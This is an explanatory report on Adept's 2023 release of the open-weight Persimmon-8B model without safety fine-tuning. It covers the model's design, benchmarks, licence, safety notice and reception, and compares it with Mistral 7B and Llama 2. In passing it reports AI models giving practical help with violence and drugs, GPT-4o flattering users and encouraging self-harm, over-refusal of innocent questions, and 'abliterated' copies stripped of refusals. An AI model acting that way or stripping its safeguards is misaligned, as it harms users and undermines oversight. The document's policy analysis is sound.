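# Adept's Open Release of Persimmon-8B Without Safety Fine-Tuning (September 2023)

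## What did Adept release, and why did it release it openly?

Persimmon-8B is a small language model that Adept, an AI startup in San Francisco, published on 7 September 2023. Anyone could download, run and modify it. Adept had added nothing to keep it from producing toxic text, and said so in one sentence of the announcement.

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. When the programmer Simon Willison tried a base model other than Persimmon-8B, it continued a numbered list with "very good divers", "very good flyers" and "very good hunters". To get anything useful from a base model, a user has to write the opening of a text and let the model finish it. A chat model is a base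 model that its developer has trained further to answer users. Safety fine-tuning is further training to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful outputs. Developers often do both kinds of training at once, but they don't have to, and a model can get better at following instructions without getting any better at refusing harmful ones.

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can screen what users send and cut off anyone who abuses the service. A developer that publishes the weights ("open weights") gives up that control, because it cannot screen the use of copies running on other people's machines or recall them.

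### Adept and its agents

Adept built agents, software that operates a computer on a person's behalf. According to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*, the company introduced itself publicly in April 2022 with about $65 million and a team that included former DeepMind, Meta and Google researchers. Co-founder Ashish Vaswani was the lead author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

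Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) presented the company's first large model, which operated web pages through a Chrome extension. The extension sent the model a simplified rendering of the page, the model output a click, a scroll or some typing, and this repeated until the task was done. In one demonstration, a typed sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. Adept acknowledged that such systems could do harm, and planned to combat misuse with machine learning techniques and "careful, staged deployment". In March 2023, Adept (2023) announced another $350 million from investors including Microsoft and NVIDIA to build an "AI teammate" for office workers.

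Adept's customers were large firms. David Luan, then its chief executive, said in an early-2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, that the company took over whole workflows for them and did not sell API access to its models or open-source models. One customer's workflow ended with a real truck setting out, so an agent that worked 60% of the time was no use. By June 2024 Luan had left for Amazon, which also hired four other co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). An internal Amazon memo in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* names three of them as Erich Elsen, Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye, who are also the first three authors listed for Persimmon.

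### The model

In *Releasing Persimmon-8B*, Elsen, Odena and colleagues (2023) released the model's weights and code for running it. They reported results for the base model, Persimmon-8B-Base, and for Persimmon-8B-FT, a version tuned to follow instructions. Persimmon-8B-FT is apparently what later catalogues call Persimmon-8B-Chat.

"8B" stands for eight billion parameters, but the published file holds about 9.3 billion because of how Adept handled the vocabulary. Persimmon has about 262,000 distinct tokens and represents each one as a list of 4,096 numbers, so a table for the whole vocabulary takes 262,000 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion, parameters. A transformer uses such a table at the input, to turn tokens into numbers, and again at the output, to turn numbers into a prediction. Many models share one table for both, but Adept kept two because sharing one would have required the training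 machines to exchange very large updates over slow connections.

The second table adds nothing to the model's capacity, and Elsen and colleagues say that Persimmon takes about as much compute to run as an 8-billion-parameter model with a shared table. Subtracting one table leaves about 8.2 billion parameters. McKay's launch-day report, *Adept Releases Persimmon-8B, Most Powerful Open Source AI Model Under 10B Parameters*, gives 8.3 billion, probably counted the same way. The model also has about 70,000 unused vocabulary entries, which Adept reserved for a later extension to images or other media. A user short of space could delete them from both tables, which saves 70,000 × 4,096 × 2, or roughly 570 million parameters.

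The more unusual feature was the context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Persimmon's is 16,384 tokens ("16K"), four times that of Llama 2, the open-weight model family Meta had released in July 2023, and eight times that of OpenAI's GPT-3. A transformer relates each token to the others through an operation called attention, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the time and memory that standard attention needs. Adept noted this on its blog in January 2023, when it introduced a post by Tri Dao on a faster method called FlashAttention. Dao was also one of Persimmon's authors, and an improved version of FlashAttention let Adept train the model on full-length sequences from start to finish. According to Adept, other open models had been trained mostly on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens.

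Adept trained Persimmon-8B on about 737 billion tokens, based on its published settings of 375,000 steps with 120 sequences of 16,384 tokens per step. Roughly 75% of the data was text and 25% was computer code. Adept said this was 0.37 times the data used to train Meta's Llama 2, which implies about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2.

Elsen and colleagues did not name the sources of that data, but described it as a uniform sample from a much larger dataset. The European Open Source AI Index's *Persimmon* entry links to the weights of both versions but not to training data or training code. Adept called the release "open-sourcing", though "open weights" is more exact, because outsiders could run and alter Persimmon but could not rebuild it or search the training text for material that leads a model to produce toxic output.

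Adept was proud of its code for running the model. Developers who want speed usually rewrite the whole procedure in C++, a faster language that takes more work to write, and then have to make every later change to the model twice. Adept kept the model in Python and addressed the two main causes of delay separately. It borrowed a heavily optimised attention routine from NVIDIA that reduces the movement of intermediate results in and out of memory. It also recorded the sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU) once and replayed it for each token, which avoids Python's overhead at every step. With a short prompt, the model produced about 56 tokens a second on a single 80-gigabyte A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

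### How good was it?

Adept called Persimmon the most capable "fully permissive" model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It supported this claim with six tests, run differently from common practice.

Many language-model tests are multiple choice, and researchers often score them without having the model write anything. Elsen and colleagues illustrated this with a question about a woman chasing a dog that does not want a bath, where one of the four possible continuations begins "rinses the bucket". The usual method takes the probability the model assigns to "rinses" after the question, multiplies it by the probability of "the" after "rinses", and goes on to the end of the sentence:

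P(rinses | question) × P(the | question, rinses) × P(bucket | question, rinses, the) × …

It repeats this for the other three continuations and takes the one with the highest product as the model's answer. Adept thought this method measured what a model knows well enough, but was a poor guide to how the model would perform in use. It instead showed the models one worked example ("1-shot") and had them write their answers, so its scores can't be compared with published figures from the probability method. Adept released its prompts so that others could repeat the tests.

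| Test | MPT 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B base | Persimmon base | Persimmon tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 27.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 49.1 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 32.5 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 64.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 28.8 | 43.8 | 34.5 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 33.9 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
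| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 12.8 | 0 / 12.2 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

Llama 2 has two HumanEval figures because it produced no valid code in Adept's runs, so Adept added the number from Meta's own paper.

The tuned Persimmon scored highest on every test except TriviaQA, where it scored 17.2 to Llama 2's 36.6. The base version of Persimmon scored 24.3 on TriviaQA, so the tuning seems to have weakened the model's factual recall, or at least its ability to give facts in the form the test required. Adept reported the low TriviaQA score but did not explain it.

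The larger problem is that the table compares Persimmon-8B-FT, which was tuned to follow instructions, with the base version of Llama 2. Such tuning should help a great deal on a test that requires a model to write out an answer in the right form. Meta had also released a tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, which would have been the natural comparison, but Adept did not include it. The only other tuned model in the table was MosaicML's MPT 7B Instruct, which scored lower than Llama 2 on most of the tests.

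Comparing the base models is fairer, and on that comparison Adept's claim to have matched Llama 2 looks generous. The two are level on MMLU and Winogrande, but Winogrande offers two options per question, so guessing would score 50, and none of the four models did much better. Persimmon is well ahead at writing programs, but it is behind by 5.6 points on ARC Easy, 9.3 on ARC Challenge, and more than that on TriviaQA. Clark (2023), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 340*, wrote that Persimmon "at times" matches Llama 2, which fits the scores better. It was still a good result for a model trained on 37% as much data as Llama 2.

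### Adept's reasons

In Adept's announcement, Elsen and colleagues wrote that small models had become surprisingly capable over the previous year, and that they wanted to give the community a better one "to build on for any use case". They hoped this would spur innovation. They thought eight billion parameters was a "sweet spot" for people without large computing resources, since a model of that size can be fine-tuned on a single GPU, runs at a decent speed on a recent MacBook and might fit on a phone.

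Models of this size can be adapted to run on a laptop, but the software Adept shipped needed more memory. According to SourcePulse's *adept-inference*, an automated summary of Adept's code repository, running the model unchanged takes a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 40-gigabyte card may be enough if the user removes the spare vocabulary entries, shortens the context or stores the weights at lower precision. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 9.3 billion parameters alone fill about 18.6 gigabytes. A hobbyist with a laptop therefore had to wait for someone to adapt the model, which the licence allowed anyone to do.

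Adept's other reason was commercial. The company was "not in the business of shipping isolated language models", and Persimmon was an early output of the program that would supply models for its products. This reason mainly explains why openness cost Adept little, rather than why openness was good. A firm that sells access to a model loses that income when it publishes the weights, but Adept was selling finished agents. The company called Persimmon the first small release in a series, and on 17 October 2023 it published Fuyu-8B, which takes images as well as text and is a small version of the model behind Adept's product. Six of Persimmon's eight authors also worked on Fuyu-8B.

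Adept may plausibly also have wanted attention and recruits from the September 2023 release, but the Latent Space interview, recorded months later, doesn't establish this. The hosts asked Luan why a company with more customers than it could take on was putting effort into being more open. He answered that Adept wanted the public to have the right idea of what an agent is, and that it was good for people to have Adept in mind when they considered their next job. But he was explaining Adept's publicity in general, and he called the change fairly recent. When one of the hosts brought up Persimmon and Fuyu by name, Luan talked about ACT-1 and image-reading models and did not discuss Persimmon.

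Luan also predicted that companies selling only general-purpose models would be "pinched" by future Llama releases. If Adept already thought so in 2023, it had one more reason to think it would lose little by giving away a small text model, though Luan did not draw that connection.

### The licence

Elsen and colleagues announced Persimmon under an Apache licence "for maximum flexibility". Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification and does not restrict how people use the model. Adept claimed to have the best model of its size only among fully permissive models. This excluded Llama 2, which the announcement describes as the most powerful model in the size range, because Meta's own licence restricted its use.

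The sources agree that the base model is licensed under Apache 2.0, but they conflict over the chat model. The European Open Source AI Index also lists the chat model under Apache 2.0, while SourcePulse's summary of the repository lists it under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Adept's announcement does not settle the matter. It gives no separate licence for the chat model, and it refers to "the checkpoint we are releasing" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights) in the singular, which may mean only the base model.

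Adept released Fuyu-8B soon afterwards under a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC, according to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for that model. This makes it plausible that the chat version of Persimmon was also limited to non-commercial use, but doesn't confirm it. Either the automated summary or the database entry could be wrong. The conflict remains unresolved because this account was written without checking the repository or the model cards on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. Model cards are short documents that describe a model's uses, limits and licence. The conflict matters most to businesses that wanted to put the chat version into a product, because only one of the two licences would allow it.

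## What did Adept say about safety, and what did it leave out?

Adept addressed safety in a single sentence of its announcement. Elsen and colleagues wrote that they had not added "further finetuning, postprocessing or sampling strategies to control for toxic outputs" because "this is a raw model release". The sentence is its own paragraph, between the list of the model's strengths and the long passage on testing.

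Adept's reason for not adding controls on the model's outputs was that this was a "raw model release". It never defined the phrase, which seems to mean publishing a model without such controls. If so, the reason only restates the decision. Adept may have thought that developers prefer to build on an unaltered model, or it may not have wanted to spend the time.

Open weights do not rule out such controls. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found no substantial difference in toxicity between open-weight and proprietary models when they were given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Those are mostly later models from larger developers, so the result is of little use for judging Persimmon, but it suggests that a developer can publish weights and still limit toxicity.

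### The three missing controls

Suppose someone writing a family newsletter gives the model the opening "My brother's cooking is". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In this simplified example, there are only four, with invented probabilities of 40% for "good", 30% for "bland", 20% for "disgusting" and 10% for "unusual". The program running the model picks one at random according to these odds, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so about one newsletter in five will call the brother's cooking disgusting.

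To fine-tune the model, Adept would have shown it many openings with civil continuations and adjusted the weights slightly each time to make the civil version more likely. The probability of "disgusting" might then fall from 20% to 1%. Ideally, the model would also become less likely to produce insults that never appeared in the examples, which is the main advantage of training over a list of bad words.

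A sampling strategy leaves the weights alone and changes how the program uses the odds to pick the next word. The simplest strategy is to ban certain words. If the program sets "disgusting" to zero, the other three words add up to 80%, so it divides each by 0.8 and gets 50% for "good", 37.5% for "bland" and 12.5% for "unusual". A ban takes little computation but is easy to get around, because the model can still write "bland, like everything else about him" without using a banned word. In a more elaborate version, a second model predicts where the text is heading and lowers the odds of unpleasant continuations.

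In postprocessing, a separate program checks the finished newsletter and blocks or rewrites it if it finds an insult. The program can use the whole sentence, so a good filter can catch the remark about everything else. A crude filter that searches for "disgusting" would also block "My brother's cooking is never disgusting".

Where a safety control sits matters a lot in an open release, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every copy, while sampling rules and filters belong to the software around the model. Adept published such software with Persimmon and could have turned on a filter by default, but any user could have deleted the filter or run the weights with other software. A default filter would have protected careless developers and their users, but it would hardly have slowed down anyone who wanted toxic text.

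Some developers try to close this gap through their licences. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes image models, supplies filters with its open weights, and its licences require users to run the filters and prohibit unlawful misuse. Apache 2.0, the licence Adept chose, imposes no such duties.

Users can undo safety fine-tuning too, though it takes more skill. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose developers expect some users to do this. For each version they consider releasing, they make an "abliterated" copy, altered to stop it refusing requests, and test what it can do. Safety fine-tuning on Persimmon would therefore have made misuse harder without preventing it. It would have helped most with people who never meant to produce anything toxic.

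### What the notice covers

The sentence in Adept's notice is about the release as a whole. It does not single out the chat model or use the word "moderation", so "Adept released a chatbot without moderation" is not quite an accurate summary.

Moderation usually means filters or rules outside the model that screen its inputs or outputs. Postprocessing overlaps with this, since filtering outputs is a form of moderation. But Adept also mentioned fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, and did not mention screening users' requests.

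The most natural reading of "further" is that none of the training Adept added was meant to control toxicity. Adept cannot have meant that none of its models had been fine-tuned, because it fine-tuned Persimmon-8B-FT to follow instructions. The lack of toxicity training very probably applies to the chat model as well, although Adept never discussed safety in connection with that model.

Toxicity is also only one kind of harm, and Adept did not define the term. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* bases its definition on Perspective, a tool that scores comments, and describes toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. That definition would not cover a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, or a well-written scam email.

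Adept's notice also does not cover calm, accurate help with a weapon. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training that model to refuse requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model of Persimmon's size and date was probably not much use for that, but it could have written a scam email, which the notice does not cover either.

### Why a model can follow instructions and still be unsafe

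Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. If every request is harmless, the model learns to do what people ask but gets no examples of requests it should decline.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in the same month that Adept released Persimmon. They trained three open models similar in size to Persimmon or a little larger (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 general instructions, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in. To make these examples, they had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write safe responses, mostly refusals, to questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They tested the resulting models on several sets of unsafe requests, including 100 malicious instructions, and used two automated scorers to rate how harmful the responses were.

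The models trained only on general instructions sometimes complied with unsafe requests. Adding about 3% safety examples (a few hundred) made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Adding too many made them refuse innocent questions, such as "How can I kill weeds?", that looked like dangerous ones.

Bianchi and colleagues did not test Persimmon, but their results make it likely that a small amount of extra training would have helped. Adept published nothing about the instructions it used. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. If Adept used similar data, its chat model, Persimmon-8B-FT, may have refused some requests without Adept intending it.

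That weakens any argument that Adept left out safety fine-tuning because of the cost. It also means a capable user could have added it later on a single GPU. But the user would have needed suitable examples, and Bianchi and colleagues knew of no existing instruction dataset designed for safety.

The omission matters more for the chat model than for the base model. If a user types "Write a rude note to my neighbour about his wind chimes", a chat model writes the note. A base model might instead continue the text as a story, with a line such as "My sister said I should, but I bought earplugs instead." To get the note from a base model, the user has to set up a text in which it comes next, for example by typing "Dear Gary, your wind chimes" and letting the model continue.

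Someone who knows how base models work can easily get harmful text from one, so the base version of Persimmon was not safe either. It could also produce abuse unprompted by imitating the worst of its training text. But a chat model lets people without that knowledge ask for something harmful directly, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that this becomes easier the better a model follows instructions. The phrase "toxic outputs" is a reasonable warning about unprompted abuse, but it doesn't adequately describe a model that does whatever people ask.

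### What the announcement leaves out

Adept reported no safety tests. All six tests in the announcement measure knowledge, reasoning or programming, so a developer could use them to compare Persimmon's abilities with another model's, but not how often each model insults people. Adept already had its models write out their answers, so it could also have tested them on a few hundred unpleasant prompts.

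It also did not describe any filtering of the training data. The notice covers controls Adept might have added to the model or its outputs, but a developer can also reduce toxicity earlier by removing abusive pages before training. Elsen and colleagues sampled their data uniformly, so they didn't favour cleaner text at that stage, but someone may have cleaned the larger dataset beforehand.

Adept did not mention bias, privacy, false information or deliberate misuse. The omission of false information is notable because the chat model had a low TriviaQA score, which Adept published without warning developers about using the model to answer factual questions.

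Adept set no limits on use and gave no advice to deployers, the people who build a model into a product for others. It did not suggest that they test the model first, add a filter or keep children from using the model. A developer who read the notice would know that something was missing but not how serious the problem was.

None of this proves that Adept did no safety work. It was developing models for products used by large firms, so it may well have tested them internally or cleaned its data. The two Persimmon model cards on Hugging Face, which were not examined for this report, may contain more than the announcement does. Adept had promised staged deployment for its agents, but that approach doesn't work well for open weights. A developer cannot recall them, so test results and advice for Persimmon would have been most useful on the day of release.

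### The notice returns with Fuyu-8B

Adept used almost the same sentence for Fuyu-8B, its image-reading model, which has the same basic design as Persimmon. In the *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, Adept again describes a "raw model release" with no further fine-tuning, postprocessing or sampling strategies to control for what it now calls "undesirable outputs".

"Undesirable" is broader than "toxic". It can include a false description of a photograph or a wrong reading of a chart, both obvious risks for a model that answers questions about images. Adept also told users to expect to have to fine-tune the model for their own purposes. This advice is more useful than the Persimmon notice, though Adept did not say what the fine-tuning should achieve or how to check that it had worked.

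Adept's wording differed slightly between its pages. In the Fuyu-8B blog post, as quoted by Clark (2023) in *Import AI 345* under the label "No safety features", Adept wrote that it had not added further "instruction-tuning", whereas the card has "finetuning". The card's term is broader, since fine-tuning includes training for purposes other than following instructions.

The larger change was in permitted use. Adept had offered Persimmon for any purpose, but it intended Fuyu-8B "for research purposes only" and released it under a non-commercial licence. These limits differ, since a hobbyist who builds a free app with Fuyu-8B is not doing research but may well comply with the licence. A ban on commercial use does little about harassment, which mostly isn't done for money, but it does keep the model out of paid products, where an untested model could reach many people who never chose to use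 it.

The card also contains short notes on risk, which the Persimmon announcement lacks. Adept warned that it had not trained the model to represent people or events truthfully, and that such models can reinforce social biases. One listed limitation is that faces "may not be generated properly", although Fuyu-8B generates only text. Adept probably copied that line from an image generator's card. The card's test results cover only image understanding, so Adept again published no measurements of harmful output.

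### Adept's transparency score

In May 2024, outside researchers published *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which scored Adept and other companies on how much they disclosed. The researchers asked 19 companies to report on their main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, and 14 agreed. Adept chose Fuyu-8B, so its score does not apply to Persimmon. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company can score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

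Adept came last, with 33 points out of 100. The mean was 58 and the highest score was 85. Adept did well on what the model was, what it could do and how to get it, but earned no points on data, risks or measures to reduce those risks.

| Area | Indicators | Adept's points | Average of the 14 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 3 | 3 | 81% |
| Basic facts about the model | 6 | 5 | 89% |
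| Capabilities | 5 | 4 | 89% |
| Training data | 10 | 0 | 34% |
| Risks | 7 | 0 | 47% |
| Mitigations | 5 | 0 | 31% |

One of the ten data indicators covers the filtering of harmful data, a topic Adept had also left out of the Persimmon announcement. Even when researchers asked directly, Adept did not disclose enough on that topic to earn the point, at least for Fuyu-8B.

The zero for risks stands out because Adept was the only company to get one. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five evaluated unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four evaluated intentional harm, such as disinformation.

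Adept's zero for mitigations is less informative because three other developers of open models also scored zero there, including the group behind StarCoder, which had the highest total score in the index.

Adept's zero for mitigations is also odd because the Fuyu-8B card had already come close to saying that Adept did not mitigate the risks. Under the scoring rules in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which the 2024 edition kept, a developer that reports not mitigating the risks earns the points for describing and demonstrating mitigations. Bommasani and colleagues remark that open developers often miss these points because they never say explicitly that they applied no mitigations.

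The scores were based on a report Adept submitted, and Adept may not have repeated its notice there, or the scorers may have decided that a sentence about undesirable outputs was not explicit enough. Maxwell Nye and Augustus Odena, who co-wrote the Persimmon and Fuyu-8B announcements, were among the Adept staff who dealt with the researchers, so the company's contacts should have known about the notice. The two points would have raised Adept's score to 35, still below the next lowest, Amazon's 41.

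## How was the release received, and how does it compare with others?

Persimmon-8B got a few favourable write-ups, and almost nobody commented on its lack of safety controls. Three weeks later, a very similar French model caused a small scandal because it also lacked them.

### Press, newsletters and forums

On launch day, McKay predicted that Persimmon would become a "cornerstone" of new applications and research. The article also relayed Adept's safety notice, but added the word "yet", saying that Adept had not "yet" taken measures against toxic outputs. Adept had not promised to add controls later, so the added word could have led readers to expect a safer version.

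Other write-ups omitted the notice. *Adept Open-Sources Persimmon-8B*, published the next day by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, covers nearly every technical feature in Adept's post but doesn't mention the missing controls. It also reports that the tuned model beat GPT-3 on ARC Challenge, although Adept's results don't include GPT-3. Neurohive's *Persimmon-8B* also omits the notice, so a developer who learned about the model from either site would not have known to look for it.

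Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was blunter. He wrote that Adept's approach to safety or ethics was "to skip it entirely and clearly announce this", a criticism that gives Adept some credit for being open. He also expected models like Persimmon to "proliferate wildly around the world" because small models need little hardware. He did not say that the spread of models without safety training would be dangerous, though a reader could easily connect the two remarks.

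Forum users discussed practical matters. In *Persimmon-8B Apache Licensed LLM*, a thread on the forum for the translation program LibreTranslate, one participant welcomed the progress on speed, context size and memory, and suggested using language models to polish machine translations. The program had translated "trivia matches" into Italian using the word for matches that light fires, and GPT-3 corrected the error. The participant had not tried this with Persimmon. On another forum, a user had hoped to test the model but thought it needed too much GPU memory.

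A limited search found no other criticism of Adept's decision, no published defence of it and no independent safety test of either version of the model. The European Open Source AI Index rates the release's openness, not its safety. A safety test would not have been hard to run. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective, a comment-scoring tool, to measure toxicity in models of about this size, including Mistral 7B, but does not list Persimmon. The toxicity of Persimmon's outputs is therefore not publicly known.

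### Mistral 7B

Mistral AI, a French startup, announced a similar release, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, twenty days after Persimmon. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) presents a model with 7.3 billion parameters, licensed under Apache 2.0 for use "without restrictions", and Mistral 7B Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions using datasets that anyone could download. Mistral made bolder claims than Adept, reporting that its model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company ran.

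According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, Mistral first published its model's weights by posting a torrent link, which lets users copy a file from one another's computers. No website can take down such a file while someone is still sharing it. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then compiled 178 questions and the model's answers. In these answers and in 404 Media's own tests, the model gave practical help with violence and illegal drugs and made a case for racial discrimination.

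404 Media found that Mistral's model would help with one act of violence but refuse to help with a similar one. Mistral had not described any safety training, so the refusals may have come from the instruction data. Persimmon's chat version could be just as inconsistent.

Mistral's announcement now includes the sentence "It does not have any moderation mechanism", referring to the Instruct model. The page shows only its original date, but 404 Media checked an archived copy and reported that Mistral had added the statement sometime after Röttger posted about the answers. Mistral did not immediately respond to the site's request for comment.

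Röttger told 404 Media that his biggest issue was that Mistral either hadn't evaluated safety or mentioned it publicly, or had run tests without sharing the results. He also thought that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start.

Adept does badly on the first complaint because it published no safety evaluation, though it did mention safety, which Mistral at first had not. Mistral's announcement had no safety figures either, but its paper on the model, dated 10 October 2023, reported a test on 175 unsafe prompts.

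Adept did what Röttger asked on the second complaint, although its notice was brief and covered only toxicity. Mistral's web page changed after publication, but McKay reported Adept's notice on the day of the release, so Adept cannot have added it later in response to criticism.

Röttger expected more of Mistral because it was well funded, its model would probably be widely used, and it was offering an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. The first and third reasons also apply to Adept. It had raised about $415 million by then, far more than Mistral, and Elsen and colleagues compared Persimmon with Llama 2 throughout their announcement. It is harder to judge whether Persimmon was likely to be widely used, but Adept plainly hoped it would be.

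Adept's honesty about the missing safety fine-tuning may partly explain why it avoided a scandal. But Mistral also publicized its release more and claimed better results, and a researcher published 178 examples of its model's answers. Nobody seems to have published a similar list for Persimmon, and one might have embarrassed Adept despite its notice.

### Who is responsible?

Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, defended the release a week after the announcement. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he said that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake". He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He thought the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse, and that "the application maker" was responsible for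 safe distribution.

Mensch has a point about applications. The right limits depend on who is using the product, and the company that builds it usually knows this better than the company that trained the model. A homework helper for ten-year-olds should refuse things that a crime novelist's writing tool should not. A tool that helps moderators sort abusive comments may even need to produce some, so that its makers can test it.

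The comparison with a programming language works less well for a chat model. Writing malware takes skill, but anyone who can type a question can get an answer from a chat model. If someone downloads the model and talks to it directly, there is also no application maker to take responsibility. People could realistically use either model this way, given that Adept was advertising Persimmon as small enough for a MacBook.

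Mensch said that application makers shared the burden with companies like Mistral, which should give developers tools to put guardrails on models and make sure they are safe. Both releases fell short of that standard. In its announcement, Mistral said only that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails, though its October paper had a section on them. Adept supplied fast code for running the model but no filter, test set or safety advice. Adept never publicly made Mensch's argument, but it would have needed a similar one to justify the release, and would then have been obliged to give developers those tools.

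### Llama 2

Meta had taken a different approach two months earlier. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company trained its chat models on data written specifically for safety, tested them repeatedly and used red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Human raters judged how Llama 2-Chat and competing models answered about 2,000 single-message and multi-message prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses. Meta also published a responsible use guide with code examples.

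Meta's results favoured its own models, and its paper acknowledges that the raters' standards were probably biased towards them. But other researchers could challenge Meta's method because Meta had described it, whereas Adept's announcement included no comparable description.

Meta also released the base versions of Llama 2, so developers who wanted a model without safety tuning could have one. This weakens the best excuse for a raw release, that developers prefer to start from an unaltered model. Adept also had a base model and a chat model, and could have given the chat model some safety training while leaving the base model raw for those who wanted it.

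| | Llama 2 | Persimmon-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 27 September 2023 |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on use | Apache 2.0 (chat version disputed) | Apache 2.0 |
| Safety training described | Yes, for the chat models | None | None |
| Safety tests published | About 2,000 prompts | None in the announcement | None in the announcement; 175 prompts in the October 2023 paper |
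| Statement that controls were missing | Not applicable | At launch | After criticism, according to 404 Media |

### Does it matter if users can remove the safety training?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning. But this is a poor reason to leave out safety training, because it still works in unaltered copies.

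A better argument for Adept's decision is that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note. Adept wanted people to build on Persimmon. A company that fine-tuned a safety-trained version on its customer-service emails, for example, might have lost some of the refusals without noticing, and might have tested less carefully because it thought the model was safe. Anyone who has read the notice should avoid that mistake with a raw model. Still, this is mainly a reason to tell developers to test again after fine-tuning, which Adept could have done by adding a sentence.

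Casper and colleagues find some evidence that removing whole fields of science or engineering from the training data makes dangerous knowledge harder for users to restore through fine-tuning. The evidence is less favorable for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, the one harm Adept named, so even in 2026 Adept would have had no reliable way to permanently prevent Persimmon from producing toxic text.

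Adept could have released the model more gradually. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving people partial access before publishing the weights, so that they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model itself. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it has published the weights. Adept could have run Persimmon on its own servers for a few weeks first, though that would have taken money and effort for a model it did not intend to sell.

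### Did documentation improve afterwards?

More developers now write something about safety, but much of it is no more useful than Adept's sentence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

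These figures count whether information is present and are a poor measure of its quality. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how the developer tested the model or when it fails. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, but documentation did differ by developer. Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more often than the makers of Qwen, a widely used family of Chinese models.

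Adept's notice has the same weakness, but it is a little more informative than "may generate harmful content" because Adept stated which kinds of control it had not added. The generic disclaimer is true of practically every language model, including carefully trained ones. Chae and colleagues want developers to go further and disclose where a model's safety behaviour comes from, including any other models that supplied training examples. For Persimmon's chat version, Adept would have had to name the instruction data.

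They also argue that a use policy is hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, the licence of 223 of the 500 models. The rights it grants are too broad to be compatible with a separate list of forbidden uses, and the licence may override such a list. Adept could have published advice on safe use alongside Persimmon, but probably could not have enforced it without choosing another licence.

Broader disclosure seems to have got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a mean score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, when Adept came last. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025, so the openness it showed with Llama 2 did not last.

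Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers scored some companies for the first time, replaced many indicators and, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several others stricter. Adept's 33 points in 2024 therefore can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores. But the new edition doesn't indicate that open developers in general had become more transparent than Adept. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

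### Would European law have required more?

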